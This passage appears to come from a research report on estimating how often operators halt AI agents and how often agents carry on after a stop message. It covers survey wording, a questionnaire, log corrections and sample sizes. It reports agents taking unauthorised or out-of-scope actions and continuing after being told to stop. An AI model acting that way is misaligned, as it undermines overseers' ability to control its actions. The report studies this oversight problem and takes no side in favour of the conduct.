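Interviews can also reveal oversight that makes halts unnecessary. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. They described setting limits in advance and planning the work with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is, but the answers help a researcher decide what to ask a larger group.

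### What existing surveys measure

Almost all the public session data come from programming, but people use agents in many other fields. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that 48% of deployed agents served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some serving several fields. They collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, analysed the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Companies including Amazon, Google and IBM supported the research with gifts.

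They report that 68% of the deployed agents run for at most ten steps "before human intervention". Intervention here means a pause for user input, since the survey asked "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required?" These pauses don't count as halts, so the figure is not a halt rate. They may even make halts rarer, as approval prompts do.

Pan and colleagues' questionnaire asked how many tasks each system handled per day. If it had also asked how many of those tasks someone stopped, the answers would have given a stop rate per task in fields that publish no logs. But the respondents were builders, who may not see every stop. Pan and colleagues also asked anyone with several systems to choose the one they knew best or the one closest to full production. They recruited through conferences, an online course and professional networks, and they advise against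 treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

No official survey appears to ask how often people stop agents. Most of the remaining figures come from companies with something to sell. TechInformed reports that Cequence, which sells security for agents, had the research firm EMA survey 202 decision-makers. According to TechIntelPro, Token Security commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to survey 418 professionals. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, published *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). Sinch, which sells messaging services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 managers for *The AI Production Paradox* (2026).

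| Source | What counted as a "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ITPro, on Salt Labs | A confirmed or suspected action that was not intended, expected or authorised | 49.8% |
| TechInformed, on EMA | An action outside the agent's intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| TechIntelPro, on the Cloud Security Alliance | An incident involving an agent | 65% |
| Okta | An AI-related security issue or close call | 58% |
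| Sinch | Shutting down or rolling back a live customer-service agent | 74% |

Only Sinch's figure involves stopping anything, and it counts withdrawn deployments, not halted tasks. A firm that restores an earlier version of its chatbot has rolled back a live agent, even if no task was under way. The published figure also has no time limit, so a firm counts if it has made one rollback since launch.

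The rate was higher, at 81%, among firms that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch suggests that these firms notice failures that others miss, though they may also have built the safeguards because of an earlier failure. Either way, a low rate in a survey like this is poor evidence that a firm's agents behave well.

None of the percentages in these surveys can substitute for H or p, but a researcher could go back to firms that reported a shutdown and ask what the agent was doing at the time.

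### How the wording of one question inflates the answer

According to ITPro, the Salt Labs survey counted respondents who had "confirmed or suspected" that an agent took an action that "wasn't intended, expected, or authorized" in the past 12 months. If the questionnaire used the same words, a respondent could say yes on suspicion alone, and the action could be harmless and permitted as long as nobody expected it.

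The widest part of the question is its scope, which takes in every agent in the organisation for a year. Suppose agents do something that qualifies in one run out of 10,000:

| Runs per year | Chance that the firm can truthfully say "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

The agents are equally reliable in all three firms. Estimating the rate per run from the share of firms that answer "yes" is just as uncertain. If every firm ran its agents equally often, a "yes" from 49.8% of them would imply about 0.69 qualifying actions per firm per year. That is about one in 5,300 runs if each firm runs its agents ten times a day, and one in 530,000 if each runs them 1,000 times a day.

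EMA's 65% combines the 29% of all respondents who reported an out-of-scope action with measurable impact and the 36% who reported a near miss. A narrower definition that excluded near misses would cut the figure by more than half. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* gives the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would be only 19% of firms. Anyone reusing a survey figure should check which group the percentage describes.

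Vague survey answers can't be converted into a rate. In a survey reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of respondents said that agents exceed their permissions occasionally or sometimes, but "sometimes" could mean once a month in one firm and 50 times a day in another.

### Which way the errors push

People remember stops that went badly better than stops that worked. Suppose an operator told agents to stop 30 times and was ignored once. If the operator remembers only 12 of those stops, including the ignored one, the reported count is less than half the true number, and the share of stops that agents ignored appears to be 8% instead of 3%.

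People also misremember older events as falling within the period they are asked about, which survey researchers call telescoping. This matters more when the period is short. If someone made ten stops this week and wrongly adds two from last week, the count is 20% too high. Two extra stops would hardly affect a yearly total, although people forget far more over a year. A researcher can reduce telescoping by surveying the same people two weeks in a row and removing from the second survey any stops they already reported in the first.

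Managers tend to hear about serious failures but miss routine stops by their staff. In Sinch's survey, 77% of technical leaders and 69% of business leaders reported a rollback. Sinch describes the two groups as working at the same organisations, but its *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes recruitment through a panel and doesn't mention pairing colleagues, so the groups may partly reflect different firms. All respondents were at least managers or directors, and even the technical ones may not have operated an agent themselves.

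Firms that have had incidents may refuse to take part or be especially keen to talk, and nobody can tell which from the replies alone. If 200 of 1,000 invited firms reply and half of them report an ignored halt, the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Operators may also be wrong about what the agent did. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents' code were about equally confident across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. In the Salt Labs survey, more than six in ten respondents thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before. Yet only 1% of EMA's respondents said they were unsure whether an agent had ever gone out of scope. The samples differ, but many people probably answer "no" when they should answer "don't know".

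| Source of error | Number of stops | Share that agents ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting routine stops | Too low | Too high |
| Moving old stops into the period | Too high | Too high if the old stops were memorable failures |
| Managers answering for operators | Too low | Too high |
| Firms with incidents declining | Probably too low | Too low |
| Firms with incidents being keener to reply | Probably too high | Too high |
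| Believing an agent that wrongly reports it has stopped | Little effect | Too low |

### A seven-day questionnaire

The questions below are for the person who starts or watches the agent. For unattended agents, that means whoever checks the results and can end a run. The researcher fills in the dates.

1. From [date] to [date], how many agent runs did you start or supervise? Count each task you gave an agent as one run.
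2. In those runs, how many times did a person or an automatic control stop or pause the agent before its task was finished? Leave out crashes, questions from the agent and single actions that you refused. Count repeated messages about the same work once.
3. How many of these stops came by each route: a stop button or key, a message to the agent, a time or spending limit, an automatic monitor, or something outside the agent's software, such as revoking its access?
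4. Think of the most recent stop by message. Why did you send it? (The work was going wrong; I wanted something different; I already had what I needed; it was too slow or expensive; another reason.)
5. What did the agent do after it received that message? (Stopped at once; finished the action under way and then stopped; began more work on the task; don't know.)
6. How do you know? (I checked a log or the affected system; I watched it; the agent told me; I assumed so.)
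7. How many times did you consider stopping an agent but let it run? What put you off?
8. Did any task require something that the agent had orders to leave alone for the time being? If so, what did it do?
9. May we compare your answers with the agent's logs for that week?

The questions about the reason and the outcome concern the most recent stop by message because people would probably pick the most dramatic one if they could choose. Each answer then needs to be weighted by the number of stops by message that the person reported. Otherwise someone who stopped an agent once would count as much as someone who did so 20 times.

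Many operators will have no stops in a given week, but this doesn't bias the average. Someone who stops an agent once a month has roughly a one in four chance of doing so in any given week. Spreading the survey over several weeks keeps a holiday or a faulty software update from dominating the results.

The request for permission to use the logs comes last because people who expect their answers to be checked may look them up first. Their memory would then seem more accurate than that of the people whose answers the researcher wants to correct.

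### Correcting memory with logs

Suppose 20 operators agree to the comparison. They recalled 12 stops, and their logs hold 30. The simplest correction multiplies everyone else's answers by the same ratio:

*corrected stops = recalled stops × (logged stops ÷ recalled stops in the linked group)*

The ratio is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, so if the remaining operators recalled 80 stops, the corrected figure is 200. But people may remember typing a message better than pressing a key. In this invented example, each route has its own ratio:

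| Route | Recalled, linked group | In the logs | Ratio | Recalled by the others | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button or key | 4 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Message | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 12 | 30 | | 80 | 175 |

The total falls only from 200 to 175, but the single ratio would have scaled the 60 recalled messages up to 150 instead of 75. Since messages are the main source of true conflicts, this would roughly double the estimated number of conflicts.

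The number of runs needs its own correction. If the linked operators recalled 12 stops in 100 runs and their logs show 30 stops in 150 runs, the recalled rate is 12 stops per 100 runs and the logged rate is 20. Multiplying the recalled rate by 2.5, the ratio of logged to recalled stops, would give 30 per 100, which is too high because the operators forgot runs as well as stops.

Matching each recalled stop to the logs shows which errors produced the ratio. Perhaps nine of the 12 recalled stops appear in the logs, two happened the week before, and one went through a phone app that the logs don't cover. In that case, the operators forgot 21 of the 30 logged stops, and the true total is at least 31. Logs miss events too, so the researcher shouldn't discard a recalled stop just because it has no match.

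With only 20 operators, one person can change the result. If one of them made 15 of the logged stops and recalled only one, leaving that person out would cut the overall ratio from 2.5 to about 1.4 and the simple estimate for the other operators from 200 to 109. Resampling whole operators, as with repeat users in session data, would show how uncertain these figures are.

Using the ratio also assumes that operators without linked logs forget as much as those with them. Operators whose firms keep good logs may look at them during the week and so remember more, which would make the correction too small for everyone else. Stops made outside the agent's software, and stops that operators only considered, have no log entries to compare with, so the researcher should report those answers separately and uncorrected.

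Researchers can also use the linked logs to check whether operators are right about how often agents obey stop messages. Suppose operators report that agents obeyed all ten logged stop messages, but the logs show new work on the task after two of them. Then p is zero according to the operators' answers and 20% according to the logs.

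## A worked estimate and how far it carries

A firm without its own halt logs or survey answers can make a rough estimate from the published data on coding agents. The calculation below starts with one million turns.

### From interruptions to candidate halts

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns in SWE-chat, and Anthropic reported that experienced Claude Code users interrupted about 9%. If these are the low and high values, one million turns would contain between 45,000 and about 90,000 interruptions.

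Many of these interruptions only redirected the agent, so the next step is to count only those whose stated reason suggests that the user wanted the work to end. On a narrow reading of Anthropic's list, these are the interruptions made because the agent was slow or excessive (17%) and those made by users who had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves (14%), for a total of 31%.

A broad reading excludes only the 32% of interruptions that supplied corrections or missing context, which leaves 68%. That includes a separate 32% whose reasons Anthropic didn't list and the 5% in which users changed the requirements, since a change can cancel work the agent has begun.

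| Turns interrupted | Narrow reading (31%) | Wide reading (68%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 13,950 halts (1.4% of turns) | 30,600 halts (3.1%) |
| 9% | 27,900 halts (2.8%) | 61,200 halts (6.1%) |

Between 1.4% and 6.1% of turns are therefore candidate halt occasions. They are only candidates because nobody has checked each one to see whether the task was unfinished and the user wanted the agent to stop.

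The inputs come from different populations. The 4.5% comes from SWE-chat's volunteers, the 9% from heavy users of Claude Code, and the reasons for interrupting from Claude Code users in general. If experienced users interrupt mainly to correct the agent, 68% is too high for them, and so is the 6.1% estimate based on it.

The low input looks steadier than the high one. Tang and colleagues quote an interruption rate of 5% from the first release of SWE-chat, and the rate has barely changed since, although the dataset has more than tripled. Anthropic's 9% comes from a smoothed curve that may be flattening among the most experienced users, but there are too few of those users to be sure that it is.

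The division of reasons into endings and redirections is this report's judgement, not Anthropic's, and the unlisted reasons make it less certain. If Anthropic listed the largest groups, each unlisted reason covers at most 5% of interruptions, so there are at least seven of them. Together they make up nearly half of the interruptions that the wide reading includes. If they divide in the same proportions as the listed reasons, the narrow reading includes 46% of all interruptions and the wide one 53%, and the range shrinks to 2.1% to 4.8% of turns.

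### Whether the agent had a choice

To estimate the number of conflicts from the number of halt occasions, we need c, the share of those occasions in which the agent still had a choice. No published study of coding sessions reports c.

| Share with a choice (c) | Conflicts per million turns, low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,950 | 61,200 |
| 50% | 6,975 | 30,600 |
| 5% | 698 | 3,060 |
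| 0.1% | 14 | 61 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The result depends far more on c than on any other input. Moving c from 0.1% to 50% multiplies the result by 500, while doubling the interruption rate doubles it and switching from the narrow to the wide reading multiplies it by 2.2.

The true value for recorded interruptions is probably near the bottom of the table, because Claude Code's interrupt key is a hard stop. If nearly all the interruptions were key presses, their conflict rate is close to zero.

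But a typed "stop" that reaches the agent during a turn may not appear in these counts at all. Key presses and typed stops therefore need separate terms:

*conflicts per turn = (k × cₖ) + (t × cₜ)*

Here k is the share of turns halted by a key press, t is the share halted by a typed message, and cₖ and cₜ are the shares of each in which the agent had a choice. If cₖ is zero, the first term is zero and the published interruption rates don't affect the estimate, which then depends only on how often people type "stop" and how often the message arrives in time. If people typed "stop" in 0.1% of turns and 80% of the messages arrived in time, there would be 800 conflicts per million turns, whether users pressed the interrupt key in 4.5% of turns or 9%.

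A firm can measure both terms if its agent's software handles the two routes separately. *Codex App Server*, OpenAI's documentation for the interface that lets other programs control its coding agent, describes one command that cancels a turn and another that adds a user's message to the turn under way. Cancellations are hard stops. Added messages can create conflicts, but whoever classifies them would have to exclude the many that only give the agent more information.

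The same action can have different effects in different products. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, pressing Enter delivers a typed message at the next safe point during the turn, while in Kimi CLI it queues the message. If a Kiro user types a message and then presses Ctrl+C, Kiro cancels the work and sends the message as a new prompt. There was a conflict if the agent had already read "stop" and carried on before the user pressed Ctrl+C, but only a hard stop if the message was still waiting.

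Counting key presses alone can also overstate the number of halts. In GitHub's Copilot, Esc cancels the current operation only when no permission request is open and no prompts are waiting. Otherwise it refuses the request or clears the queue, and the agent keeps working. According to Anthropic, pressing Esc on Claude Code's screen for managing background sessions returns the user to the command line while the sessions keep running. The log should therefore record the software's action instead of the key press.

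A small study would narrow c enough to remove most of the uncertainty in the table. Suppose a researcher reads 500 halts, including typed ones, and finds that the agent had a choice in 25. The share is then 5%, with a plausible range of about 3.4% to 7.3%, so the highest value is about twice the lowest.

### How each choice changes the answer

The next table changes one choice at a time and leaves the rest of the calculation alone.

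| Choice | Result | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4% to 6.1% of turns | |
| Redirections counted | 4.5% to 9.0% of turns | Up 3.2-fold at the low end, 1.5-fold at the high end |
| Interruptions for slowness left out | 0.6% to 4.6% of turns | Down 2.2-fold at the low end, 1.3-fold at the high end |
| Turns without tool calls left out | 1.7% to 7.7% of turns | Up 1.25-fold |
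| Abandoned sessions added | 3.0% to 6.1% of turns | Up 2.1-fold at the low end, no change at the high end |
| Hard stops excluded, if they are 95% of halts | 0.07% to 0.31% of turns | Down 20-fold |
| Hard stops excluded, if they are all the halts | 0% | Down to nothing |
| Per session instead of per turn | 0.09 to 0.37 halts per session | The number is 6.1 times as large |
| Per hour of agent work | 0.13 to 0.56 halts per hour | The number is 9.1 times as large |

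Counting redirections means including every interruption, so the estimate returns to the range the calculation started with. That range is narrower because it doesn't depend on the uncertain sorting of interruptions by reason. A firm that wants a dependable figure quickly could publish this one, as long as it doesn't describe it as the rate at which users abandon tasks.

A user who stops a hanging command may want the agent to try again. If every interruption for slowness was of this kind, the low end of the estimate falls by more than half.

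The row on tool calls concerns turns in which the agent only wrote text. Liu and colleagues found that 20.2% of Copilot turns consisted of a single model call with no tool use. If Claude Code has the same share and nobody halts such turns, excluding them raises the rate by a quarter.

The row on abandoned sessions assumes that developers threw away the work in 20% of sessions and that each of those ended with one extra halt. At 12.7 turns per session, as in SWE-chat, this adds 1.6 percentage points to the low end. The low end would be 2.2% if 10% of sessions were abandoned and 3.8% if 30% were. The high end doesn't change because Anthropic's data don't depend on anyone committing code. One halt per abandoned session is probably too many, since some developers let the agent finish and then reject the result.

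The session figures use the mean of 6.1 turns per session that Liu and colleagues report for Copilot. Their totals imply a mean of about 7.0, which would raise the session figures by 15%. The share of sessions that contain a halt can't exceed the average number of halts per session, so it is at most 9% on the low estimate and 37% on the high one.

Products with the same halt rate per turn can have very different rates per session. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the median number of user messages was one for Codex, five for Claude Code and eight for OpenCode, another coding agent. If halts were independent, the chance of at least one in a session would be 1.4% to 6.1% with one turn, 7% to 27% with five and 11% to 40% with eight.

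The hourly figures use the mean length of a Copilot turn, which was 396 seconds. The median was 63 seconds, and using it instead would make the hourly rate more than six times too high.

These rows don't show how often agents continue after being told to stop. If 5% of halts left the agent a choice and it continued in 2% of those cases, one million turns would contain between 14 and 61 continuations. Both percentages are assumptions, and the 2% is the value used for the invented deployments at the start.

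### Planning a study for one firm

Suppose a firm expects a conflict in about one session in 1,000 and wants to measure that rate to within 25%, with 95% confidence. The low estimate implies this rate if about one halt in 85 leaves the agent a choice.

For rare, independent events, the precision depends almost entirely on how many events the study finds:

*k = (1.96 ÷ r)²*

Here k is the number of events and r is the margin of error as a share of the rate. With r = 0.25, k is about 61, so the firm needs about 61,000 sessions. A margin of 50% would take 15 events and 15,000 sessions, while a margin of 10% would take 384 events and 384,000 sessions. If the true rate is one in 5,000, the 25% margin requires about 305,000 sessions.

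The firm doesn't know the rate in advance, so it could continue the study until it has found 61 conflicts. It should fix that number before it begins. Otherwise someone may be tempted to end the study in a week when the figure looks good.

The 61,000 sessions have to be independent, but one person's sessions usually aren't. Baumann and colleagues classified sessions by user behavior, such as giving vague requests or making many precise corrections. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions matched that user's most common type, although this is partly because one type dominates the whole dataset.

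The following table uses the design effect described earlier, with an assumed likeness (ρ) of 0.1 between one user's sessions.

| Sessions per user | Design effect | Sessions needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61,000 | 61,000 |
| 1.7, as in Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions | 1.07 | 65,000 | 38,000 |
| 4.2, as in one week of Copilot data | 1.32 | 81,000 | 19,000 |
| 30, as in SWE-chat | 3.9 | 238,000 | 7,900 |

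It is more useful to sample a few sessions from each of many users than to sample heavily from a few. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so 1.7 sessions per user over seven months must cover only a small part of what they did. A firm with a large user base can sample in the same way.

A small firm can't solve the problem by running the study longer. As each user contributes more sessions, the equivalent number of independent sessions approaches the number of users divided by ρ. For 500 developers and a ρ of 0.1, that limit is 5,000, which corresponds to about five conflicts and a margin of error of nearly 90%. For very rare events, ρ may be well below 0.1, so the firm should estimate it from a pilot.

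The limit applies when the firm wants to predict how other people, such as next year's recruits, would use the agent. If it logs all 500 developers and only wants to describe them, it isn't sampling users, so the required number of sessions falls back towards 61,000. Collecting that many would take about 29 weeks at 4.2 sessions per developer a week. The agent's software will change several times in that time, so each record needs to include the software version.

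Sessions can cluster by project as well as by user. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment persists across adjacent sessions in the same code repository, so two developers on one project may run into the same problems. The firm should calculate its margin of error twice, once by resampling whole users and once by resampling whole projects, and report the wider one.

The study should also cover complete weeks, because one that ran only from Monday to Friday would miss the longer weekend sessions. In Liu and colleagues' data, sessions averaged 27 to 33 calls to the model on weekends and 22 to 28 on weekdays.

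If a stop drill shows that the log catches only 80% of the halts that create conflicts, the firm needs about 76,000 sessions to find 61 of them. False alarms need a separate correction, as in the earlier section on model judges.

Even a study that finds 61 conflicts would measure obedience only roughly. If the agent carried on in six of them, p would be about 10%, with a range from 5% to 20%. Staging several hundred halts in a drill is a much easier way to narrow that range than waiting for more real ones.

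### Borrowing the rate in other sectors

A rate measured on coding agents may not hold in other fields. Anthropic notes that code is unusually easy to test, compare and review before release, and that supervision may develop differently where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Software made up nearly half of the tool calls in its API sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

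The consequences of a late stop may differ too. Only 0.8% of the actions in that sample appeared to be irreversible. Stop latency matters more for agents that trade or publish news, because they can't reverse a completed sale or undo the effect of a story people have already read.

In finance, the halt might be a kill function. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading requires investment firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. If an agent is selling 100,000 shares in small batches and a risk officer uses the kill function with 40,000 left, that is a halt occasion. It is a hard stop if the firm's software also blocks new orders.

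If the software only cancels the existing orders, the agent may see just the cancellations and submit the orders again. This isn't a conflict, because the agent hasn't been told to stop, although the firm has the same problem as if the agent had disobeyed. The conflict arises when the agent can still place orders and is also told that trading must stop.

Before borrowing a coding rate, the firm would need to count how often someone used the kill function while an agent had an unfinished trade. It would also need to know how many of those times the agent received the instruction and could still trade, and how many hours its agents spent trading.

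Energy companies get orders to stop from outside the firm. In North America, a transmission operator, which runs part of the high-voltage grid, can send a power plant an operating instruction. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standard TOP-001 requires the plant's operator to comply unless it physically can't or complying would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. An instruction can order a plant to hold its output at the current level, so an agent halfway through raising the output would have to stop.

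A coder would need an extra category here. If the plant physically can't comply, the agent has no choice and there is no conflict. If the plant could comply only by breaching a safety requirement, the agent has carried on for a reason the standard allows. Suppose there were 50 conflicts and the agent carried on in five, four of them for allowed reasons. Reporting p as 10% without mentioning this would overstate the agent's disobedience fivefold, because it carried on without an allowed reason in only 2% of conflicts.

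The company should count the instructions that required an agent to stop or hold work in progress, not those that only set a new target. It also has to know whether each instruction reached the agent or whether a person in the control room carried it out directly. A year of data would be better than a month, because a heatwave or storm can produce many instructions in a few days and affect many plants at once.

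An editorial hold keeps a news story from publication until a set time or until someone clears it, often because of a press embargo. The Nature journals, for example, let reporters see papers before publication on condition that no coverage appears before a stated time. An agent working under such an embargo could write and translate a story but not publish it until that time.

The newsroom should count the stories that an agent was otherwise ready to publish while a hold was in force. If 400 stories were on hold in one month but the agent was ready to publish only ten of them early, that month had ten halt occasions. Counting all 400 would make the figure 40 times too high. The newsroom also needs to know whether its publishing system would have refused the story anyway, because that would make the hold a hard stop.

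A firm in any of these sectors can test the coding rate before relying on it. The starting estimate is 13 to 56 halts per 100 hours of agent work. If the firm logs 100 hours and finds two halts, the coding rate doesn't apply to its agents. If it finds 30, the rate of halts may be similar, but c could still be very different. A trading desk that stops agents with a kill function can record the same number of halts as a programmer who types "stop".
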